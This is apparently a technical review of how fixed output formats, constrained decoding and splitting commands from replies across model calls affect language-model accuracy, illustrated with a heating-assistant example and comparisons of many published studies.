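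The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer. It can also introduce new mistakes, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. A variant that uses fewer tokens keeps everything in one call. The model writes freely until it signals that it has finished, and then the software starts blocking tokens. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

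A developer can therefore reduce the performance lost to a fixed format without splitting the reply from the command, and doing so doesn't always require a second call. The Natural Language Tools design both reduced this loss and split the reply from the command.

### Long schemas and short limits

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a fixed format hurts a model's performance depends on how much ability the model has to spare. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free form and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free form and 52.5% in JSON.

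The JSON in this test was unusually demanding. The instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, rate its difficulty, list common mistakes, check each step and describe another way to verify the answer. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached that limit 49% of the time. Haiku's accuracy recovered to 84.0% when Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, so most of the drop came from the token limit.

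GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, but its score still fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and raising the limit barely helped. When Fan requested the same content in ordinary prose, the model scored 53.7%. The extra content therefore explains some of the drop from 62.3%, and writing it as JSON explains more.

Fan also varied the length of the schema in a separate set of runs:

| Model | Free-form | Answer field only | Reasoning and answer | List of steps | Long schema |
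|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A short schema with a field for reasoning barely lowered scores. With only an answer field, GPT-4o fell to 17% because it had nowhere to work out the answer. Two later runs of Sonnet with the long schema gave 60% and 63%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but it leaves some doubt about whether Sonnet really is unaffected by the long schema.

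Formatting later helped here as well. Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON in the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, recovering 80% of its loss, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87% of its own.

Fan's evidence that a fixed format also lowers the accuracy of the strongest models is weaker. On 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). With extended thinking on, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

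Spare capacity is also hard to define. Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy in free form, so accuracy can't be the measure of it. Fan points to length instead. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. That explains why Haiku ran out of room, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss.

### When the cost disappears

Yuan and colleagues found little evidence that producing a fixed format reduces GPT-4o's performance. They compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight sets of questions, including school mathematics, credit decisions and computer code. They repeated each comparison with five versions of the instructions, some of which told the model to act as a chef or a detective, so that the results would not depend on one wording. After pooling the results, they found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

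The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of question set and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, only two pairs showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking swapped objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy at joining letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the format had no effect. On one set of only 40 questions, a change from 25% to 33% was not significant. The larger sets are better evidence that the format has little effect. On school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 95.4% in plain text and 95.1% in JSON.

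The results for models that appear in more than one of the three studies show that the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Fan, like Yuan and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, and found no loss on school mathematics. On hard problems, a loss appeared only when the schema was long or left no room for reasoning. Yuan and colleagues used a short schema with a reasoning field, and many of their questions were easy for GPT-4o. Haiku 4.5 appears in both Fan's study and that of Lee and colleagues. It lost nothing with a two-field format in either study, and fell sharply only with the long schema.

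Smaller open-weight models, however, lost accuracy on hard problems even with two fields. Yuan and colleagues also found effects more often in small models, in 7 of 24 cases, and found none in o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

### Forced and blocked function calls

Some interfaces let a developer force a model to respond with a function call, also called a tool call. When Fan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the hard mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free form. The model wrote only the function's inputs, with no reasoning before them, and its median response was less than half as long as in free form.

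Calling a function does little harm to a model's performance if the model can reason first. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so only 8 times in 100 and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote out its reasoning before calling the function in the same response, and also scored 57%. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o's results with function calls differed significantly from its results with plain text on only one of eight question sets, where function calls did better.

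Forcing a call has another drawback in an assistant that also answers questions. If the user only asks whether 25 degrees is too warm, the model still has to send a command.

Constrained decoding can also cause the opposite failure, in which a model stops calling a tool. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this with the search tool in a business application after they required the application's replies to fit a JSON schema. Without the schema, the same model called the tool normally. They reproduced the problem in several open-weight models and traced it through SGLang, a program that runs such models.

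Qwen models start a tool call with a tag whose first character is `<`. The JSON schema required the output to start with `{`, so the software blocked the tag and the model could not call any tools. The output still passed every format check. Some responses contained empty lists. One had "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field, and another had `need_search` set to true although the model had not searched.

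If the schema applies while the model can still call tools, a heating assistant could return a correctly formatted reply about the nursery without adjusting the thermostat. Li, Zhang and Lv fixed this with two passes. The model first calls whatever tools it needs without a schema, and the software then applies the schema only to the final reply.

### Separating format from task inside the decoder

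Two-pass generation separates the task from the format in time. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, separate them at every token instead. In their method, DECO-G, the language model's prompt contains only the task and does not mention the format. A second, much simpler model estimates how likely the finished text is to fit the format after each possible next token. The software multiplies the two probabilities:

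```text
p'(token) ∝ p(token) × q(token)^γ

p(token) = probability from the language model
q(token) = estimated chance that the finished text will fit the format
γ        = strength of the steering, normally 1
```

Suppose the required format includes the phrase "The final answer is", and the model has just written "The". For the next word, it gives "total" a probability of 0.60 and "final" 0.10. The helper estimates the chance of a correctly formatted ending at 0.02 after "total" and 0.90 after "final". Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.012 for "total" and 0.090 for "final", so "final" has a probability of 88% when the products are rescaled over just these two words. DECO-G can therefore steer the text towards the format several words in advance, whereas ordinary constrained decoding only permits or forbids each token.

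The helper is a hidden Markov model, a statistical model simple enough for software to add up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Deng and colleagues trained it on more than a million responses from the language model it assists. On school mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, DECO-G always followed the required format and scored 85.2%, compared with 75.7% for constrained decoding in JSON.

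That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because DECO-G only had to produce a set phrase and not a JSON object. Constrained decoding with the same kind of phrase scored 81.3%, so DECO-G's gain over it was 3.9 points. The gains for two Qwen models were 5.9 and 3.4 points.

DECO-G took 1.67 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, while the constrained decoding software took 2.64 times as long. DECO-G needs a separate helper for each new language model, and complicated formats slow it down. It also needs the model's token probabilities at every step, so it suits models that developers run themselves.

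### Commands that need little reasoning

Most of these tests use mathematics or logic puzzles. Interpreting a simple command such as "set the heating to 19" is closer to classification, where fixed formats did little harm or even improved results.

Deng and colleagues ran one test that resembles filling in a command. Models read an article and named the people, places and things that played a given role in an event. DECO-G scored at most 3.5 points out of 100 higher than constrained JSON on matching each item to its role, and with one Qwen model constrained JSON did slightly better. On school mathematics, DECO-G scored more than 9 points higher for two of the three models.

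A format can still change answers that need no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared one-word answers to requests such as naming a tree. When the prompt required a data format, six of the models shifted measurably, all towards the most common answer. This would matter little for "set it to 19", which has one right value, but it might matter for "make it cosy", where a model could choose the most common temperature regardless of the user's habits.

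Evidence from actual commands is thin. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, where the format also rules out wrong values. In *ToolScan* (2024), a test of function calling, structured output did worse because of format errors, which software can sometimes repair after generation. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaideep Ray with calendar commands. All the commands fitted the schema, whether the prompt only described it or the decoder enforced it, but the two methods differed in how many commands were correct. Ray recommends separately reporting how often the output fits the schema, how often it is right, and how often it fits but is wrong.

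## Giving commands and replies to separate model calls

A developer who splits the reply from the command has to decide what each call sees, in what order the calls run and where each output goes. The last decision has a simple answer. Only the command instance's output goes to the parser, and the reply instance's output goes only to the user:

```text
command instance  →  parser  →  checks  →  executor
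reply instance    →  the user's screen or loudspeaker
```

### Keeping replies away from the parser

In this setup, command-like text in an answer has no effect. If someone asks what a thermostat command looks like, the reply instance can write a complete JSON object that sets the nursery to 30 without changing the heating. If an application instead searches the text of a combined call for JSON, the same answer could turn up the heating.

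Even with the rule, a reply instance can report an action that never happened. This is less likely if the instance runs after the executor has finished and its prompt includes the result.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant in commercial use that follows this rule. A large model, the orchestrator, plans and calls tools, and a smaller one, the generator, writes the final reply. The generator can be smaller because it doesn't have to plan. With a single call, a model could tell a customer that "an agent can help" without transferring the customer to anyone. In the new design, only the orchestrator can make the tool call that starts a transfer, and the generator can only explain it.

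Commands and replies can also be kept apart without separate calls. Built-in tool calling puts them in separate blocks, and *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) presents a speech model with two parallel channels, one for spoken words and another for function calls. The function channel produces a filler token when no call is needed, and training the model on this filler helps prevent unwanted calls. This arrangement follows the wiring rule, but both channels draw on the same context, so neither job has its own prompt.

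### Three designs and the heating request

Most split designs resemble one of the three in this table.

| Design | Call | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Router | Message, recent conversation, list of instances | Name of the instance to use |
| | Chosen instance | Message, its own instructions | A reply or a command |
| Selector and responder | Selector | Message, list of tools | Tools to run |
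| | Responder | Message, results from the tools | A reply |
| Planner, caller and summarizer | Planner | Message, steps so far | A plan for the next step and the call to run next |
| | Caller | Message, steps so far, the plan | A command |
| | Summarizer | Message, steps so far, the last plan | A reply |

A router separates commands from replies only if each model instance behind it handles only one of them. *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2024) describes a virtual-reality simulation in which a person talks to three robots. A GPT controller acts as the router and passes each utterance to the robots it concerns, which may be one, several or none. Each robot has its own GPT-4 instance that both calls functions and answers the user, so the controller divides the work by robot but leaves the two jobs combined.

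Suppose a heating assistant has a router that sends each request to one of two single-task instances, one that answers questions and one that writes commands. Neither can fully handle the request "Is 25 degrees too warm for a baby's room? If so, set it to 19." If the router picks the question instance, the user gets an answer but the room stays at 25. If it picks the command instance, the room may go to 19, but the user gets no answer, and a call meant only for writing commands has to determine whether 25 degrees is too warm for a baby.

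The application could send "Is 25 degrees too warm for a baby's room? And set the kitchen to 21." to both instances at once, because neither half depends on the other. When the command depends on the answer, as with "if so", two parallel instances might contradict each other, so one call has to make the judgement and the application has to pass it to the other. Passing information from one model call to the next is called a *handoff*, and some of the information can be lost in the process.

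With a selector and a responder, the selector makes the judgement. In the Natural Language Tools design from Johnson and colleagues, its output for the nursery might be:

```text
Thinking: A baby's room should be 16 to 20 degrees, so 25 is too warm.
Set temperature – YES
Read temperature – NO
Holiday mode – NO
Assessment finished.
```

Software searches this text for the word YES, runs the chosen tool and passes the result to the responder. The list has no place for the room or the number 19, so a real heating assistant would have to extend it.

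The responder also needs the selector's judgment of whether 25 is too warm, not only the result. If it receives only the nursery's new setting of 19, it has to make that judgment again. It is worse if the selector wrongly judges 25 acceptable and chooses no tool. The responder then receives no result, and may correctly tell the user that 25 is too warm while the heating stays on. Passing on the selector's judgment would make the two outputs consistent, though in this case both would be wrong.

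Some designs pass information in only one direction. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, the small model that chooses the tools doesn't receive the main model's replies. This saves tokens, because a reply can run to several hundred. But if the assistant says that 18 degrees would also be fine and the user answers "do that, then", the small model's input doesn't include what "that" refers to.

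A planner, a caller and a summarizer keep a shared record of steps. The design comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*. It would handle the request as follows:

1. The planner writes that a baby's room should be 16 to 20 degrees, so 25 is too warm and the nursery should go to 19. It ends with "Next: Caller".
2. The caller reads the plan and writes the `set_temperature` command.
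3. The executor runs the command, and the application adds the result to the record.
4. The planner reads the record, finds nothing left to do and ends with "Next: Summarizer".
5. The summarizer reads the record and tells the user that 25 was too warm and the room is now set to 19.

The model writes its assessment of the temperature once, and every later call can use it. If the planner rates 25 as acceptable, it skips the caller and goes to the summarizer. The planner can also revise the plan when a tool fails. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a video-search service had stopped working, and the planner instructed the caller to try a different one. The heating request takes four model calls in this design and one in the combined design.

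### A laboratory assistant with one component per job

*VISION* (Mathur, Yager and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built around a router. It runs at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, on an X-ray beamline, a station where visiting scientists direct X-rays at samples. The scientists have only a few days a year at the beamline, and VISION lets them type or speak instructions instead of spending some of that time learning the beamline's Python commands.

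Each component has one job and its own prompt. A speech model first turns spoken instructions into text. A classifier then labels the message with one word, such as `Op` for operating the instrument, `Ana` for analysing data or `Notebook` for taking notes. Messages labelled `Op` go to the Operator, a model that writes Python code for the instrument. The user sees the code and can edit it before confirming. The software then enters the code into the instrument's command line as if someone had typed it. In a demonstration, the researchers used VISION to heat a thin polymer film and record how its crystal structure changed.

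General questions go to a chatbot in a separate tab, so the user decides where to send each message. The chatbot's output never reaches the instrument. If a command depended on the answer to a question (an "if so" request), the user would read the answer in one tab and give the command in the other.

A classifier's output format can greatly affect its accuracy. Mathur and colleagues tested ten models on 99 messages and scored each model from 0 to 1 with a measure that counts both missed and wrong labels. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.95 when it had to return one word and 0.37 when it had to return a list of zeros with a one in the right position. GPT-4o scored 0.92 and 0.91, respectively. A router can output a single word, which even small models can write reliably.

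Qwen2, which the installed classifier uses, scored 0.81 with one-word labels. The best model scored 0.96, but some of its mistakes could affect safety. For example, it sent the remark "Loading sample BZ02. Sample is oriented vertically" to the Operator, although the remark contains no instruction. An instance that can only write commands can't respond properly to a remark unless its prompt allows it to return nothing.

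Correctly routed messages can still produce bad code. The installed Operator model, Qwen2.5-Coder, got 77.5% of 120 short instructions right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 83.3%. The researchers had improved the prompt using the same 120 instructions, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. A small model, Phi-3.5, often made its code invalid by adding explanations outside the comments, even though it had only one task.

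Splitting also lets a developer choose settings for each job. Mathur and colleagues want the Operator to give the same output every time, while the Analyst can have more freedom to interpret what the user wants. They measured how well the parts work but did not compare VISION with a single call that does everything, so their figures don't show how much the split contributes.

### When replying is itself a command

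Rasa's *LLM Command Generators*, part of the documentation for a framework for building assistants, describes a call that never writes to the user. It reads the conversation and returns a list of commands. The main ones start a *flow*, which is a procedure that the developer has written in advance, or fill a *slot*, which is a piece of information the flow needs. If a banking assistant has asked a yes-or-no question and the user replies "yes. Oh what's my balance?", the output can be:

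```text
SetSlot(slot_name, True)
StartFlow("check_balance")
```

A list of commands can therefore handle two requests in one message, which a one-word label cannot. For questions that no flow covers, the model outputs another command, `search and reply`, which can start a separate component that looks for an answer in the company's documents. When a message could mean several things, the model can list the possible flows, and the assistant then asks the user to choose. This gives the command instance a harmless output for unclear messages, which VISION's Operator lacks.

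The "if so" would still be a problem. Rasa's default prompt tells the model to use `search and reply` only when no flow fits, to start a flow when it is unsure between the two, and to use only information from the user. For the nursery request, the model would probably start the thermostat flow with the slots set to nursery and 19. The question would go unanswered, and the heating might go down whatever the answer was. A developer could prevent this by adding a step to the flow that compares 25 with the recommended range before changing anything, so that ordinary software makes the judgement and neither model call has to pass it on.

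### Natural Language Tools

The best-known figures supporting a separate call for tools come from the October 2025 study by Johnson and colleagues. They invented two assistants, one with seven tools that handles bookings for a music venue and one with eight tools that offers mental health support. For each assistant, they wrote 16 messages and decided in advance which tools each message needed. For example, a customer who complains about an earlier conversation and asks for a person needs both a recap of that conversation and a transfer to staff. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the tools the message needed.

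Ten models each handled every message five times, with two versions of the prompts and two ways of choosing tools. Across these 6,400 trials, average accuracy was 69.1% with built-in tool calling and 87.5% with the YES and NO list. All ten models were more accurate with the list. Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%. The other eight gained about 12 points on average, with GPT-5 gaining 6.

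Johnson and colleagues attribute part of the gain to less interference between tasks, but the prompts in their appendix show that both sides of the comparison were single-task instances. The prompt for built-in tool calling also told the model only to analyse the message and call the relevant functions, and did not ask for a reply to the user. The absence of a reply therefore can't explain why one side did better.

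The gain must come from the other differences, such as how much the required format hurts performance and the list that makes the model decide about every tool. Messages that needed several tools failed more often with built-in calling, which suggests that the list keeps models from overlooking a tool. A developer could get that benefit by adding such a list to a combined call.

The reworded music venue prompt for built-in calling also contained a mistake, because its description of the tool for recalling an earlier conversation is about the venue's website. This may have lowered the score for that version, but it can't explain the main result, because the gain was larger with the original prompts (21.2 points) than with the reworded ones (15.4 points).

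The study also didn't test the responder, the second half of the design, so it doesn't show how well the responder would have used the results. Each trial was a single call that chose tools for one message, with no earlier conversation and no tool inputs. Johnson and colleagues found that their method used 31.4% fewer tokens, 905 per trial against 1,319, but those counts leave out the responder's prompt, the conversation and the reply, which a working application would need.

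With built-in tool calling, a model that needs no tool can answer the user in one call. Natural Language Tools always takes at least two, even to answer a thank-you. A heating assistant that mostly answers questions would make a selector call for every message, and most of those calls would select no tool.

### The replication

In July 2026, Somma, Plante and Premji tested the same idea in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*. They wrote new software and ran the same messages through 14 models, for a total of 8,560 trials. Accuracy was 62.3% with the YES and NO list and 47.4% with built-in tool calling. Eleven of the 14 models did better with the list.

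The average hides large differences:

| Model | Built-in calling | YES and NO list | Gain | Gain in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.8% | 61.9% | +43.1 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69.7% | 90.0% | +20.3 | +17 |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 81.9% | +1.6 | +6 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.8% | 67.2% | −0.6 | +50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 48.3% | −33.7 | +12 |

Somma and colleagues attribute the near tie for GPT-5 and the reversal for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the training in built-in tool calling that strong models now receive. This may be true of GPT-5, but it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because the same model scored 95% with the list in the original study. The replication also has Gemini data for only six of the eight test conditions.

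The score of 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 is even harder to believe. The model scored 85% with built-in calling in the original study, and the replication logged no errors for it. Six of the 32 messages need no tool, so if the test software failed to record any of Claude's tool calls, it would mark only those six correct and give a score of 6/32, or 18.75%. The match doesn't prove this happened, but a fault in the test software is much more likely than a leading model almost never choosing the right tool.

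Somma and colleagues stress that built-in calling produced 755 errors and the list only 51, a 93% reduction. But Mistral 7B and a Qwen model caused 627 of the 755 errors. Mistral 7B has no built-in tool calling, so it was bound to fail all 320 of its trials. The Qwen model failed 307 of 320, and the data for its list condition are incomplete.

The researchers counted Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as 0% accurate with built-in calling. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use them, since a few lucky successes would otherwise look like high accuracy. The correction also raises the overall gain, which would otherwise be 10.4 points. The other ten models gained about 9 points on average.

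The authors work on Sage.is AI-UI, a company's platform for running AI models, and sent all their requests through it. A school in Montreal funded the study. The authors have no obvious financial interest in whether the list beats built-in calling, but their platform could lose tool calls between the test and the models. Their conclusion that for production systems the choice "is not a close contest" is much stronger than their results for GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro support.

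The replication makes it more credible that the list helps weaker models choose tools. Like the original, it used one selection call per trial and included no tool inputs or replies, so it provides no evidence on whether generating the reply in a separate call helps.

### Separate models for separate jobs

Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to use online services. They compared a single model that plans, calls tools and answers with several ways of dividing those jobs. Their own system, α-UMi, uses three copies of a model, each trained first on the whole task and then on its own job as planner, caller or summarizer.

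The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models on services they had seen in training. An invented name is a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The last two columns show how often the model's action matched a reference solution, and how often it correctly chose whether to call a tool, answer or give up.

| Arrangement | Invented names | Matching actions | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
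| One model, all jobs together | 2.32% | 53.3% | 81.9% |
| One model, a separate prompt for each job | 2.96% | 51.8% | 85.1% |
| Three models, each trained only on its own job | 7.71% | 45.1% | 87.5% |
| Three models with shared first training (α-UMi) | 0.57% | 58.9% | 88.9% |

α-UMi invented names about a quarter as often as the single model. Without the shared first stage, however, splitting more than tripled the single model's rate. Shen and colleagues think that a model trained only to write calls doesn't learn enough about the task as a whole. The damage was smaller with services that the models had not seen in training, where the rate was 2.52% without the shared stage, 2.26% for the single model and 0.45% for α-UMi.

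α-UMi also received more training than the single model, which could by itself explain an improvement. The researchers checked this by continuing to train the single model, and its errors on the training data almost stopped falling. More training would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

The second row is the most relevant to developers who use the same model twice with different prompts. The arrangement in that row chose the next step more accurately than the single model, but it wrote slightly fewer matching actions and invented slightly more names. With unfamiliar services, it wrote slightly more matching actions. Most of α-UMi's advantage in writing commands therefore came from training a separate copy of the model for each job, which developers cannot do by changing the prompt.

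These models are old, so their rates are not a guide to those of current models. GPT-4, without any special training, invented names in about 6% of cases on the same test. The lesson about training may stay relevant longer, because teams still train small models to write commands. A small model trained only on commands may lose the understanding of conversation it needs to interpret a request.

### One call that writes code

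If much of the trouble comes from the format of tool calls, a developer can change the format and keep a single call. In *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a short Python program that calls the tools as functions. For a heating assistant that can read the thermometer, the program might be:

```python
if read_temperature("nursery") > 20:
    set_temperature("nursery", 19)
```

With JSON, the model would have to request the reading and then use the result to decide in a further call. Here the "if" is part of the command, and the software that runs the program checks the condition. The model still has to know that 20 is the limit for a baby's room and tell the user what it did.

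*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) compared this method with JSON tool calls. Researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers gave 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI 309 tasks from a standard test of function calling. Eleven models did as well or better when they wrote code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and the five Anthropic models gained between 0 and 6.5 points.

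Averaged over all 14 models, though, code scored 77.0% and JSON 78.6%. Three older OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. They wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break, and Python rejected the whole program. The other eleven averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON. Writing code therefore replaces one kind of malformed command with another. An error can also do more damage, since one bad line can stop every call in the program.

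A model's age doesn't fully predict whether it has this fault. With the same instructions about line breaks, GPT-5.4 mini had it, while the smaller and earlier GPT-5 nano did not. As with combined prompts, a developer would have to test the particular model.

Code was most useful for long jobs. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the calls when it had to make 70 independent ones at once in JSON, but it always left some out when it had to make 100. With code, it could write a loop, and it made all 100. In 52 tasks where one call depended on the result of another, its accuracy rose from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code. Thirteen of the 14 models also finished these tasks sooner with code, because they didn't need a new model call for each step.

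The results for dependent calls need some caution. The functions in the test only returned their inputs, so the model had to compute any result the next function needed within the program, such as the circumference of a circle. A heating assistant can't compute a room's temperature like this. If it writes a program before it has seen a reading, the program has to handle whatever the thermometer returns, including an error.

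Patel and colleagues also tested only function calls. Their JSON prompt told the models to add no prose, and neither method required the models to answer a user's question. As in the Natural Language Tools experiments, the models already had a single task with each method. The study shows that newer models can often write more accurate commands in code than in JSON, but it doesn't compare a combined call that uses code with a separate call for commands.

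## Malformed commands and how software reads, repairs or rejects them

Even a model call that only writes commands will sometimes return text that the application can't use. The application can then discard it, which leaves the user's request undone, or try to infer the intended command, which risks running one that nobody asked for.

### Where software can catch each failure

ToolScan, the 2024 test of function calling, sorts errors into seven types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists them as invalid output formatting, invented function names, wrong input names, wrong input types, wrong input values, too few calls and repeated calls. The table groups them by the first check that can catch them.

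| Failure | Heating example | What can catch it | ToolScan's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | A sentence before the JSON | Parser | Invalid formatting |
| Unknown command name | `warm_room` | List of commands | Invented function names |
| Schema violation | `"room"` instead of `"target"` | Schema check | Wrong input names, wrong input types |
| Valid but wrong | The kitchen instead of the nursery | Comparison with the request | Wrong values, too few calls, repeated calls |

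The first three rows list malformed commands, and constrained decoding can prevent most of them. A few wrong values also violate the schema, such as a temperature of 190 when the maximum is lower.

A repair turns a malformed command into a valid one, which gives the user what they asked for if the repair is right. A wrong repair replaces an error that software could easily detect with a valid but wrong command.

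### How often commands are malformed

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. In 26 of them, the model's output did not always match what the receiving software required. For example, the finance module of h2oGPT, a document-processing program, needed JSON but sometimes got a different kind of list, which it couldn't decode. Even when the JSON was readable, the model occasionally left out a dollar sign or wrote the time in the wrong format.

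Shao and colleagues tested DB-GPT, an application that turns requests in ordinary language into database queries. On 1,534 test requests, 24% of the queries had syntax errors. DB-GPT did not try to fix them and told the user only that an application error had occurred. The researchers found that applying fixed rules, or asking the model again with the error message, could correct 26.9% of the faulty queries. That would reduce the share of queries with syntax errors from 24% to about 17.5%.

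Al-Safi, Ibrahim and Steenson (2025), in *Vega*, describe an assistant much like the heating one. It uses GPT-3.5 to control lights, a fan and sensors attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer. The team tested it with about 622 messages written by another model and sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 36% |
| Wrong logic | 23% |
| Faults in the web application | 18% |
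| Model service took too long | 14% |
| Faults in the hardware | 9% |

The model's own mistakes, in the first two rows, make up 59% of the errors, not 59% of all commands. Vega succeeded with 68% to 84% of commands, depending on the length of the messages.

One of the malformed commands came from a request to turn on an LED and check the temperature:

```text
Model's output:   {"action": "led_control", "parameters": "on"}
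Required format:  {"function": "set_led", "parameters": {"state": "on"}}
```

A person can easily see what the first line means, and a program could correct it, but the temperature would still go unchecked unless the model made another call.

The wrong-logic errors are harder to detect. Vega might turn on both the fan and an LED when told to turn on the fan if the temperature was above 25 °C and the LED otherwise. A schema check would pass both commands because each is valid on its own.

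Malformed commands are rarer in more recent tests with a short schema. In *Latency-Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models for Natural-Language Robot Navigation*, Das, Hussain and Nawaz (2026) asked 14 models to turn instructions such as "Go to the docking station" into a JSON object with a destination for a simulated robot running ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. They report that smaller models produced readable commands about 95 to 97% of the time. Their tables give overall success rates of 94.0% and 95.7% for the weakest model, Mistral-7B, and at least 99.5% for the others.

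These rates can overstate the system's accuracy in two ways. First, the software could ask the model again when a command was malformed, and the command counted as a success if a later attempt worked. Second, a trial counted as a success if the robot finished without a collision, a timeout or a parsing failure, even if it went to a destination the user didn't mean.

### Four ways to handle one broken command

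Suppose that the heating assistant's schema has exactly three fields, all of them required: an action, a target and a temperature, which must be a number. The user has asked for the baby's room to be set to 19, and the model writes:

```text
Sure, here is the command:
{
  "action": "set_temperature",
  "room": "nursery",
  "temperature": "19"
```

This output has four faults: a sentence precedes the JSON, the closing bracket is missing, the target field has the wrong name, and the quotation marks around 19 make it text instead of a number. The application can respond in four ways, each handling the model's output more freely than the one before.

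A **strict parser** rejects the whole of a malformed output, so the application runs none of its commands. This prevents the application from running a command the model didn't write, but it also discards outputs whose meaning is obvious. The application must also tell the user that nothing has changed, more clearly than DB-GPT did.

**Tolerant parsing.** A tolerant parser skips to the first opening bracket, ignores the text before it and adds the missing bracket at the end. The result is readable JSON:

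```json
{
  "action": "set_temperature",
  "room": "nursery",
  "temperature": "19"
}
```

The schema check still rejects this because the target is missing and the temperature is text. But the software can now identify both errors, and report them or try to fix them.

Even these small changes can cause errors. The discarded sentence might have been a condition, such as "Run this only if the window is closed". The text might also contain two JSON objects, a first attempt and a correction, and software that takes the first one would run the command that the correction was meant to replace.

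A missing bracket can mean that the output reached its length limit. In this example, all three fields are complete, so only the bracket can be missing. But if the model had written the temperature without quotation marks and the output had stopped after `"temperature": 1`, adding a bracket would set the nursery to 1 degree. Model services usually report why the output ended, so the parser can skip the repair when the output reached the limit.

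**Deterministic repair.** The next step is to apply fixed rules that the developer wrote in advance. One rule renames `room` to `target`, and another converts text that contains only digits to a number:

```json
{
  "action": "set_temperature",
  "target": "nursery",
  "temperature": 19
}
```

This fits the schema and is what the user wanted. The rules need no further model call, take almost no time and always treat the same input the same way, so the developer can test them one by one.

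A badly chosen rule will also make the same mistake every time. Suppose the model writes `"19,5"`, with a comma as the decimal mark, as is common in much of Europe. A converter that treats commas as thousands separators will remove the comma and produce 195.

**Asking the model again.** The application can instead return the output to the model with an error message, such as "Unknown field: room. Missing field: target. The temperature must be a number." The model then writes a new command, which goes through the same checks.

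This can fix mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, but the model might also change parts that were already right, such as changing 19 to 20 while renaming the field. The application can guard against this by comparing the two versions and rejecting any change to a value that the error message did not mention.

### How to ask again, and when to stop

Systems that prompt the model again after a malformed command differ in how much information they give it. Das and colleagues' software sent exactly the same prompt up to three times. If the output was still malformed, the software logged a failure and sent nothing to the robot.

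In *LLM-based Robot Task Planning with Exceptional Handling for General Purpose Service Robots*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used fixed reminders instead. Their robot had eight actions, such as "move to" and "look for obj", and the model had to return a list of them. If the format was wrong, the software added "Please note the format of the answer!" and asked again. If the list contained an action that didn't exist, such as "find", the software reminded the model to use the actions provided. After five failures in a row, the robot abandoned the command.

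The robot's model produced a correct plan for 83 of 100 test commands. Some of the wrong plans used only real actions in the right format, so nothing triggered the software to request a new plan. For example, when the model was asked to tell the user the gender of the person at the exit, its plan included moving to the exit and looking for a person, but not saying anything to the user.

The results for Mistral-7B suggest that repeating the same prompt does little good. If attempts failed independently of one another, the chance of three failures in a row would be:

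```text
P(three failures) = f^3,   where f is the chance that one attempt fails

If P = 0.06, as for Mistral-7B with 94.0% success, then f ≈ 0.39
```

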